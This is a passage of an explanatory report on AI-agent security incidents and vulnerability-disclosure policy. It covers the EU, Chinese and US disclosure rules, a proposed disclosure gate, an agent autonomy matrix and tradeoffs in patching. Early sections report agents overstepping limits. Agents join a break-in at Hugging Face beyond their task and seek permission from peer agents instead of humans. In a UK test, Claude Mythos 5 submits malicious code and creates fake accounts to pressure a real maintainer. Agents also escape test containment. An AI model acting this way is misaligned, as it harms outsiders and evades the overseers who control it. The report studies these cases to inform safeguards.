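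Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September it sent an email to an inbox for security reports from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

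OpenAI apparently did not notice what its agent had done for about 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email. It knew for at least the last 29 days but had not told Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI replied that it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*).

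Australia had already suffered a break-in. Its staff needed to check their records and decide whether to close the portal, and one sentence would have been enough for them to begin. Finishing the investigation before reporting is more reasonable when a finder has only discovered a flaw, because a maintainer can do little with a vague report. The flaw was also still there in September, when Services Australia confirmed it, so anyone else could have used it while OpenAI was preparing its account. The email called the matter a security vulnerability and went to the address for tip-offs, which probably made it look like a routine report from an outsider.

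OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. That limits the harm, but the data belonged to the agency, which could not check OpenAI's statement until it knew about the incident.

### A maintainer who had not agreed to a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem. It gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and the developers' security filters turned off. On 28 July, its staff noticed data leaving the test system. They reviewed 122 runs and found ten in which agents had acted against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Those runs included 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

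In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. That outcome depended on someone who did not know about the test. AISI had the authority to accept the risks of internet access for its own systems, but not for someone else's project.

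The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. In the paper's simulated version of the exercise, the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

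AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access as a standard part of its security tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This change would probably have prevented the attack, but the Hugging Face case shows that agents without direct internet access can still find a way online.

### Relying on an agent's own limits

One argument for relying on a model's trained limits is that they work as fast as the model does. At Hugging Face, agents took thousands of actions over a few days, and OpenAI's staff could not have approved each one even if they had been watching. Trained limits also apply wherever the agent goes, including places nobody has thought to guard. AISI makes the related point that people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised, so it matters whether a model respects the limits it has been given.

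Some evidence also suggests that such limits can work. One agent recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and refused to join. Another stopped short of shutting down the company's machines because it judged this unethical. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but dropped the idea after it consulted the other agents and one objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

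In later experiments, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and harness it uses in its products, and their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. Most customers therefore face a much lower risk than these cases suggest. But a developer tests dangerous abilities with its strongest models and weakest safeguards, so it cannot count on those protections during the test.

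The agents that found the message board behaved much worse. Of the 533 active there at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. They are a selected group, because tens of thousands of agents were running and most never found the board, perhaps often because they could solve their tasks. Still, these are the agents whose limits were really tested. Many of them knew they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

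Strangely, the agent that dropped the idea of sending a researcher a polite email continued to take part in the break-in. It also asked other agents for permission, and no person knew that it had asked.

None of the agents told a human what was happening, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A developer could, with little effort, give every agent a way to alert staff, but an agent that considers reporting somebody else's job might still not use it.

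The agents could often tell that an action was outside their task, and Mythos 5 could say that it would hurt real people, but knowing this did not reliably stop them. Explaining the rules better would help only with failures caused by confusion, which was not the main problem. An agent's restraint is still useful because it may prevent an attack that every other safeguard misses. But when a mistake would harm an outsider, restraint is a poor substitute for a barrier or a person's permission before the agent acts.

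### What OpenAI has changed

After the breach, OpenAI stopped all work with the research model and its derivatives. Its August report sets out broader changes. High-risk tests are no longer allowed to reach the live internet, even indirectly, and several independent barriers now surround them, so that one unknown flaw should not be enough for an agent to get out. OpenAI has also extended automatic monitoring of the agents' written reasoning to the training and testing of its most capable models.

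The most relevant change is to how staff respond to warnings. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pages someone at any hour for the most serious alerts. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have had to show that it was harmless to keep it running.

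This matters more than the improved monitoring. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company designed the system with that breach in mind. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, 11 days before the agents got out again, but it did not lead anyone to stop them.

OpenAI was also developing tools to stop every test of a given type at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody answered an alert. It promised to clarify "decision rights" in such incidents, including who may pause activity, isolate systems, tell affected parties and approve a restart. Clarity about who could tell affected parties and approve a restart would have been useful on 7 July and in the Medicare case.

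*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July that would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. The bill addresses a different problem, because OpenAI could already have stopped the run in June. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

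The new rule will also be hard to follow if false alarms are common. Security tests produce a lot of suspicious behaviour by design, and each pause delays research a company wants to finish. After pausing many harmless runs, staff may be quicker to dismiss the next alert as false.

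## Governments' claims on undisclosed flaws

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told Australia, and it chose when to do so. Some governments now set disclosure deadlines by law. The European Union requires software makers to report a flaw once attackers are using it, while China requires them to report flaws even if no one is exploiting them. The United States has no such general requirement for companies, but it has a procedure for deciding whether its own agencies may keep secret the flaws they find.

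### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a page from NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre. The full product rules take effect in December 2027.

The Act places the main duty on the manufacturer, meaning anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. A manufacturer must report any "actively exploited" vulnerability in its product, which is one where there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without the owner's permission. The report goes to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a national response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. ENISA's *CRA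 Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes the website that handles these reports.

| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A final report on the flaw's severity, the fix and anything known about the attacker |

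The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and if it is slow, the national team may tell them instead. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into a product. The maximum fine for manufacturers is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* by the law firm BCLP.

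The European Commission issued guidance in July. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duty to report exploited flaws continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for these flaws, but a customer complaint or a news story can start the reporting period.

Open-source stewards have lighter duties. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. It must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must report actively exploited flaws only to the extent that it helps develop the software, and severe incidents only if they affect the systems it provides for that development. The article on stewards does not mention the paragraph that sets deadlines for reporting exploited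 flaws, though a careful steward would probably meet them anyway. The Linux Foundation's *Step 3* advises projects to tell users as well, which usually means publishing the information. A volunteer who publishes a library on their own, outside any business, is normally neither a manufacturer nor a steward.

The national team that receives a report passes it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. It can delay this on security grounds, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way. In the most sensitive cases, even ENISA gets only general information at first. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the additional rules on these delays.

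### China's two-day rule

China's industry ministry (MIIT), internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued rules on vulnerabilities in network products in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as in force, and Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) treats them as current law.

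Vendors must pass all vulnerability reports to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, whether or not the flaw has been used in an attack, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. They must also keep a channel open for reports and retain records of those they receive for at least six months.

Summaries of the rules disagree about who else must report. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) says that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. Chambers applies the two-day deadline to network operators. But in Mok's (2021) translation, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the duties fall on "a network product provider". HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*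 quotes a separate article that only "encourages" other organisations and individuals. Independent researchers therefore do not seem to be required to report, but a network operator in China would be wise to assume that the deadline applies.

B2B Cyber Security reports that researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). They may tell a foreign manufacturer about a flaw in its own product, but they may not share the information with any other organisation or person abroad.

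The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, accuses China of using these reports for attacks. Its researchers suspect that state hackers get a steady supply of zero-days from MIIT's database. The rules make this possible, since the ministry can learn of a flaw long before users get a patch, but that doesn't prove that a particular attack began with a vendor's report.

### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

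The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws that the government finds or obtains. "Equities" are agencies' competing interests in a flaw. An intelligence agency may want to use it to spy on a foreign government, while the agency that protects civilian networks wants the vendor to fix it.

The process dates from the Obama administration. The White House published an unclassified charter for it in November 2017 (The Washington Times, 2017). Calls for openness had grown after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked secret National Security Agency (NSA) attack tools, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

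Under the charter, an agency submits a flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. Those with an interest in the flaw say whether they want to disclose it or keep it secret. If they cannot agree, a board of ten departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce and the CIA, tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for intelligence or police work. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. Other options include warning allies, or telling users how to reduce the risk without revealing the flaw. Each year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

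The process does not cover publicly known flaws, badly chosen settings, misuse of a product's normal features, or products designed without security. The most important exception is for flaws covered by agreements with foreign governments or private companies. An agency could therefore buy an exploit under a contract that forbids disclosure, and the board would not get to decide whether to disclose the flaw.

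### One flaw under three sets of rules

Suppose a shipping company has an agent review the software it uses, and the agent finds the missing length check in the example server. A software firm sells the server, other manufacturers have built the server's code into their products, and nobody has seen an attack.

| | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shipping company must tell | Nobody | MIIT within two days, if the duty covers operators | Nobody |
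| Once it knows, the software firm must tell | Nobody | MIIT within two days | Nobody |
| The shipping company may publish before there is a fix | The Act does not forbid it | Only in coordination with the firm and MIIT | The equities process does not forbid it |
| After evidence of an attack, the firm must tell | ENISA and a national team within 24 hours, and affected users | MIIT, by the same two-day deadline as before | Nobody under these rules |

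In Europe, the shipping company could keep the flaw secret indefinitely without breaking the Act, or voluntarily report it to ENISA or a national team. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. This won't apply to the shipping company, because it uses the server but doesn't sell it.

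In Europe, reporting duties change most when there is evidence of an attack. The software firm must send an early warning within a day, even if it has no patch. Other manufacturers whose products contain the exploited flaw must send their own reports when they become aware of it, so a single flaw could lead to hundreds of notifications.

In the United States, the equities process would matter only if an agency also knew about the flaw. If the NSA's own agents had found it, officials could be discussing whether to keep it while the shipping company was writing to the vendor, and neither would know about the other. After an attack, CISA could add the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws, which would give federal agencies a deadline for patching it. The deadline is typically three weeks, although it was three days for PHP2Shell. The Record's *CISA to allow researchers to report vulnerabilities*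 describes a form, introduced in May 2026, for researchers to nominate flaws for the catalogue.

### Unread alerts and shared code

These rules work best when a person discovers one flaw and a single company makes the affected product. Agents make it harder to decide when somebody has "discovered" a flaw or "become aware" of an attack. Suppose a software firm's monitoring agent records an attack early on Saturday, and nobody reads the record until Monday. If the firm became aware on Saturday, it has by then missed the EU's 24-hour deadline. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to decide in advance what counts as awareness and who judges it.

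China's two-day deadline raises a similar problem for a vendor that uses agents to search its own code. If the two days start when an agent writes a report, the ministry will receive many false reports. But if they start when a person confirms the flaw, a vendor can postpone the deadline by leaving reports unread.

The EU's definition of exploitation also requires a "malicious actor". OpenAI's agents exploited JFrog's software without permission, but arguably no one acted maliciously. If this had happened after 11 September, JFrog could have argued that it did not have to report the flaws as actively exploited. The duty to report severe incidents might still have applied, because it doesn't depend on malice.

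China's limits on foreign contacts work especially badly for shared code. A researcher in China who found the PHP2Shell flaws could apparently have told PHP's maintainers, but probably not Cloudflare, which was preparing filters for software it had not made. The researcher would also have had difficulty joining the coalition without official approval.

The US board can debate only a handful of flaws at each meeting, but AI agents could supply hundreds. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the expected surge in AI-found flaws requires the government to change how it decides which ones to retain. Daniel knows the process well from serving as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

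### Gold Eagle and early access to models

In early May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US administration met the heads of the leading AI companies. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* reports that the administration proposed mandatory vetting of models before release, similar to the approval of new medicines.

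The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) asks officials to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the NSA uses secret tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that its section on the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing. But later that month the government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, so developers might reasonably doubt that their cooperation is fully voluntary.

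*Policy Pulse* objects that the scheme makes early warnings from AI companies normal for the government, but not for the people who defend computer systems. The order partly addresses this by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. That would help the hospital that gained little from Project Glasswing, provided it has someone who can use the tools.

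The order also created a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer. It is meant to reduce duplicate scanning, check reports, decide which flaws are most urgent and get fixes to operators.

CISA's August guidance presents Gold Eagle as an addition to existing disclosure programmes. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), companies should keep reporting active attacks through the usual channels. The firm also warned that a law protecting companies from liability when they share threat information would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. Without that protection, companies could be sued over what they share, which would give them less reason to join a voluntary scheme.

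Gold Eagle began with VINCE, the platform through which CERT/CC receives reports. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced a replacement from CISA and said that all reports to the agency would have to go through the new platform after 17 November. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that by late November the White House was also reorganising its cyber staff after a change of leadership.

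Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports experts' views on what Gold Eagle could achieve. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure firm Luta Security, saw real value in a clearinghouse that removes false and duplicate reports before they reach maintainers. But she said CERT/CC had too few analysts for the work, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. She also said the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate scans only among its own members, since other researchers will still scan whatever they like.

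Other proposals concern shared vulnerability records. In August, the US standards agency NIST asked for advice on modernising the national vulnerability database. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a response by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system. An article excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) goes further and calls for a coordinated national and international effort including governments, vendors, operators and emergency teams. The EU's platform is probably the closest thing to an international clearing house, but its compulsory reports cover only severe incidents and flaws that attackers are already using.

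### The case for a state role

One reason to give governments a say is that the public can hold them to account. Parliaments can change a law, and courts can rule on it. Nobody elected Anthropic to decide which companies could search their own software first, or OpenAI to decide which governments heard about PHP2Shell.

The public can scrutinize some government decisions much better than others. Anyone can read the EU's deadlines and argue that they are too short. The US charter is public too, but the board discusses individual flaws in secret, so citizens cannot judge whether it was right to leave one undisclosed. An independent inspector with access to the secret files would help, though the public would have to trust the inspector.

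Governments also see more of the threat than a single company can. They may know which industries a foreign intelligence service is targeting, or that the same criminals have attacked several companies that don't talk to each other. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that informing people about a vulnerability and what to do about it is "a really important role for the government". A list of the three flaws that spies are most likely to exploit would help a small maintainer who has 40 reports to work through.

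Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor sees no need for Gold Eagle because he thinks the private sector is doing the job well. He also points out that Congress had already given CISA the task of warning people, before the administration cut the agency's staff and froze many of its partnerships. His second point is more persuasive. Companies evidently saw some use for governments, since the PHP coalition itself brought them in. But that doesn't explain why a new body under the Treasury would do better than a properly staffed CISA.

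The strongest argument for a state role is that governments can compel vendors to act. In Europe, a vendor that hides an attack now risks a large fine. From December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which must normally be at least five years. This requirement may do more good than the reporting duty, because reporting a flaw to the authorities does not fix it.

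Reporting duties and fines have limits, though. Even if the country had been in the EU, the Act would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach to Australia, because OpenAI did not make the portal. Fines also cannot produce a patch when the maintainer is an unpaid volunteer.

### Stockpiles, leaks and rival states

A government that learns of a flaw may decide to use it. The order that created Gold Eagle directs the Treasury to consult the NSA, which also looks for flaws to exploit. The order doesn't mention the equities process or forbid agencies from using the clearinghouse's information for espionage. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed might therefore prefer to tell only the vendor.

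Easier rediscovery makes each secret flaw less valuable and more dangerous to keep, even if defenders of stockpiling are right that espionage can prevent attacks and that spies need some unknown flaws. Suppose another party has a 2% chance of finding a retained flaw each month. By the board's annual review, the chance that someone else has it is 22%. If the monthly chance is 20%, the chance by then is 93%. These invented rates suggest that a yearly review is far too slow if agents often find the same bugs. The board could have an agent search for each retained flaw every month, then disclose the ones the agent finds easily.

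Governments can also lose control of the flaws they keep secret. The Shadow Brokers' leak is the best-known case, and The Washington Times noted in 2017 that attackers had since used lost government tools in large attacks. A central store of unfixed flaws would be just as tempting to attackers. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand projects and companies "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

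*Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that intruders got into some systems at the US Treasury's financial crimes unit in November 2026. Nothing suggests that they reached the Gold Eagle clearinghouse's data, which is handled on other platforms. But the Treasury oversees Gold Eagle, and Chinese state-backed groups were accused of breaching the department in 2024 and 2025.

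One reply is that large stores of unfixed flaws already exist in private hands. Anthropic's queue alone holds tens of thousands of candidates, and closing Gold Eagle would not make those stores safer. The better remedy is to hold less information. The EU's first reports need to describe only the general nature of a flaw and its exploit, and ENISA must share information about unfixed flaws on a need-to-know basis. A clearinghouse that checks and compares reports needs more detail, though it could delete the proof of concept once the maintainer has a copy.

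The EU also spreads the risk of a leak among many recipients. If each of the 27 national teams had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 24%. That risk is easier to accept when attackers already have the flaw, because operators get a warning and at least one attacker learns nothing new. The same arrangement would be much harder to justify for a flaw that nobody has attacked.

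A company that sells the same product in many countries may have to tell several governments about a flaw, and some of them may want to use it against the others. If the EU or the United States required reports of all unexploited flaws, China could cite their example to defend its own law. If they didn't require these reports, fewer governments would have the details of a flaw before a patch exists, although China wouldn't change its law as a result.

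A government also cannot rely on controlling the supply of models. The strongest models come from American companies that may agree to early access, but Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already found new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, an open-weight model. British and American government testers judged Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models, but an early-access agreement with American developers does not limit its use.

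## Proposals to authorise each kind of action separately

Governments, companies and maintainers each have good reasons to control some of what happens after someone finds a flaw, but much weaker reasons to control all of it. Confirming a flaw on a private copy puts nobody else at risk. Reporting it takes up the maintainer's time. A bad patch can break the systems of operators who didn't write it, and publishing the flaw early exposes users to attack. Because these risks fall on different people, some recent proposals address separately who may approve each kind of action, and on what evidence, instead of giving one party control of them all.

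### A gate for disclosure

The most detailed proposal is FedTrust-CVDv2, which Syed and Khan set out in October 2026. The organisations handling a flaw would keep a numbered record of the case, and any important change to the evidence, the recipients or the text of a notice would create a new version. Before anything goes out, an ordinary computer program called the gate would check the request against the current version. AI agents could summarise evidence, suggest recipients and draft fixes, but they could not sign as a person.

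The gate's rule is

Permit = *I* ∧ *E* ∧ *V* ∧ *H* ∧ *B* ∧ *F* ∧ *C*

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the gate refuses a request if even one of the seven conditions fails.

| Letter | What must be true |
|---|---|
| *I* (identities) | The people and organisations involved are entitled to take part |
| *E* (evidence) | The evidence is current and within the agreed scope |
| *V* (verification) | Others have checked the flaw as thoroughly as this action requires |
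| *H* (human approval) | A person with the right authority has approved the action |
| *B* (binding) | The action, recipients and text are exactly those that the person approved |
| *F* (current status) | Nothing has changed or lapsed since, and nobody has revoked an approval |
| *C* (institutional conditions) | Outside requirements are met, such as those for CVE numbers |

The strictest form of verification requires separate organisations to each run three tests. The example server must return extra letters when sent a false length but not when sent a correct one, and the repaired version must not return extra letters when sent a false length. Two agents working for the same company do not count as independent. A private report requires less verification and can be sent before a repair exists.

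| Action | Minimum evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Report privately to the vendor | Credible observations, with the scope checked and doubts labelled | A responsible human reviewer |
| Add a recipient | A reason to think the flaw affects them, and a verified contact | A delegate of the vendor or coordinator |
| Publish an advisory | A reviewed text, the current version of the case, and test results or a recorded exception | Designated human signers |
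| Publish a CVE entry | An accepted record and a public reference | The organisation authorised to do so |
| Send an emergency notice | A credible sign of urgency, and a text reduced to what defenders need | A person on call |

Suppose a reviewer approves sending version 3 of the server report to the vendor. Before it is sent, an agent notices that a large hosting company also uses the server and adds the company to the recipient list. The flaw and the evidence are the same, but the request no longer matches what the reviewer approved, so *B* fails and the gate blocks it. The new list also creates version 4, which cancels the earlier approval. Someone acting for the vendor or coordinator must now check that the company really runs the server and that the address belongs to it. This stops an agent from treating permission to tell one party as permission to tell another. The drawback is that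 every change to the list requires another approval, and the PHP2Shell coalition's list would have changed often.

### What the test of the gate showed

Syed and Khan ran the gate on 675 constructed requests, in 27 groups of 25. One group met every condition, and each of the other 26 had a single deliberate fault. The gate accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones. They then removed one safeguard at a time and ran the same requests again.

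| Safeguard removed | Invalid requests accepted |
|---|---|
| Checkers must come from different organisations | 50 |
| Tests must include an honest input and, where one exists, a repaired version | 75 |
| The evidence must match the approved evidence | 25 |
| The recipients must match the approved list | 25 |
| The text must match the approved text | 25 |
| Revoked approvals must not count | 50 |

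Each group had 25 requests, so these numbers mostly reflect how many groups tested each safeguard, not which safeguard would prevent the most harm. Syed and Khan wrote both the rules and the test cases, so the perfect score means the program follows its own rules. Nobody has tried the program in a real disclosure, where it might also slow people down.

The paper describes how PHP2Shell could have fitted into the scheme, but does not claim that the gate would have prevented the early attacks. The gate would probably have done little to stop the CVE numbers from leaking, since a person who knows a number can post it without going through the gate. It might have held back Chainguard's early release, but only if Chainguard had connected its publishing system to the gate.

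The gate also has no row for a vendor's decision to sell a product with flaws it already knows about. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that this decision now matters more than the cost of finding or fixing flaws, because users' exposure depends on how many known flaws the vendor repairs before release. Vendors tend to postpone expensive repairs, which often require changes to a product's basic design. The list of postponed flaws is also valuable to anyone who steals it. Customers bear much of this risk but usually cannot see the vendor's decision, and a gate that controls only disclosure leaves that decision entirely to the vendor.

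### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Operators face a similar choice about their own agents. Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, which he summarises for the training organisation SANS, is a table in which a security team records what its agents may do. Zeltser distinguishes an agent's authority (what it may do) from its autonomy (how independently it may do it). For example, an agent can have the authority to delete suspicious emails but need a person's approval for each deletion.

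Zeltser describes five levels of autonomy. At the Manual level, a person does everything. At Advisory, the agent recommends an action and a person carries it out. At Supervised, the agent acts only after a person approves that particular action. At Conditional, it acts alone within set limits and passes exceptions to a person. At Independent, it acts alone and a person audits the results. The biggest step is from Supervised to Conditional, because the agent starts to act without a person approving each action.

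The team chooses a level for each of five kinds of action, rather than one level for the whole agent. The table illustrates this with made-up settings for a hypothetical agent that looks after a company's servers.

| Kind of action | What a mistake can do | Example | Possible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Expose private data | Look up which machines run the faulty program | Independent |
| Write | Cause damage that costs something to undo | Install the patched version | Conditional, ten machines at a time |
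| Send | Put out a message that nobody can take back | Warn customers of an interruption | Supervised |
| Spend | Use up a budget before anyone notices | Rent spare machines | Conditional, up to a fixed sum |
| Delete | Destroy something permanently | Remove old customer records | Supervised |

If a single level covered every action, the company would have to either let the agent delete records without approval or make a person approve every harmless lookup. Separate levels avoid this. They also let the company give the agent more freedom with an action once it is easier to undo, for instance by having the agent move suspicious emails to a folder from which an administrator can restore them.

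Every permission expires on a set date, and the agent gets more or less freedom depending on its record. A major change of model also prompts a new review, since the agent earned its record with the old model. These are sensible practices from ordinary security management, but writing a limit in a table does not enforce it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew what their task allowed and went further, so an operator should also remove the technical permissions that an agent is not supposed to use.

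### The case for patching without asking

Installing patches is harder to fit into such a table, because both acting and waiting can do serious harm. The argument for letting agents act alone is that attackers now move too quickly for people to confer first. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports a case involving MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. After exploit_agent, operators also have to assume that once a fix is released, they have limited time to install it before an attack.

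Operators are much slower. According to CyberScoop, citing a report by the telecoms company Verizon, in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

Some authorities have therefore started to push organisations to patch faster. CISA (2026) issued a directive in June that tells US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone the rest. The shortest deadline is three days, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to "update by default", with automatic updates and, where possible,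 hot patching, which repairs a program while it is running.

Installing patches automatically cannot help before a patch exists, as in the MONAI Label case. In *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026), Dick O'Brien of Symantec says organisations should assume attackers will exploit a flaw and prepare other defences. Symantec sells such defences, but the advice is sound for zero-days and for old systems that no longer get updates.

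### When the patch causes the outage

In November 2026, a series of outages hit banks, airlines, technology companies and the US government. Rushing to patch flaws found with AI can itself cause glitches, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Former security officials have given a similar warning, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*.

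The clearest example is an internal NSA network that went down on 17 November. The agency said this happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA.

The other cases are weaker evidence that rushed patching causes outages. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix, but did not say whether the fix was for security, and said AI had not caused the problem. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The government found no sign that the outages were connected. So rushed patching probably caused one of the outages and may have contributed to others.

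More patches are being released, so there are more that could go wrong. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing. These patches change parts that many other programs depend on, so one bad patch can stop many of those programs from working.

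Most patches do not need that kind of hurry. According to Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, people had published 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will use, but an operator who treats all 100,000 as emergencies risks many failures in order to avoid a much smaller number of attacks.

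An operator can compare the two dangers for a particular machine. Let *a* be the chance of a successful attack while the operator tests the patch, and *A* the cost of that attack. Let *b* be the amount by which testing lowers the chance of an outage, and *B* the cost of an outage. Testing first is worthwhile when

*b* × *B* > *a* × *A*.

Suppose two days of tests would cut the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, an outage would cost €100,000, and a break-in would cost €2 million. Testing then saves €1,500 on average, so it is worth the wait only if the chance of a break-in during those two days is below 0.075%. The chance may be that low for a machine with no connection to the internet, but is unlikely to be for a public web server with a flaw that attackers are already using. If an outage would also cost €2 million, as it might in a hospital, the limit rises to 1.5%.

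### Approval in advance, staged rollout, rollback and veto

Operators do not have to choose between signing off every patch and letting an agent install whatever it likes.

| Method | How it works | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | A person sets conditions, and the agent acts whenever a patch meets them | Immediate | The conditions may not fit a new case |
| Staged rollout | The agent patches a few machines, then more if those keep working | Fast for the first machines, slower for the last | A defect may appear only later |
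| Rollback | A person or agent restores the old version if something fails | The patch can go in at once | The flaw returns, and some changes have no way back |
| Human veto | The agent announces a patch and installs it unless someone objects | A fixed wait | Nobody may read the announcement |

Approval in advance is the only one of these proposals that lets a person decide before the emergency, when there is time to think. CISA's four criteria would be reasonable conditions: whether the machine faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. A company might allow a patch to be installed immediately when all four indicate high risk, and require ordinary testing otherwise.

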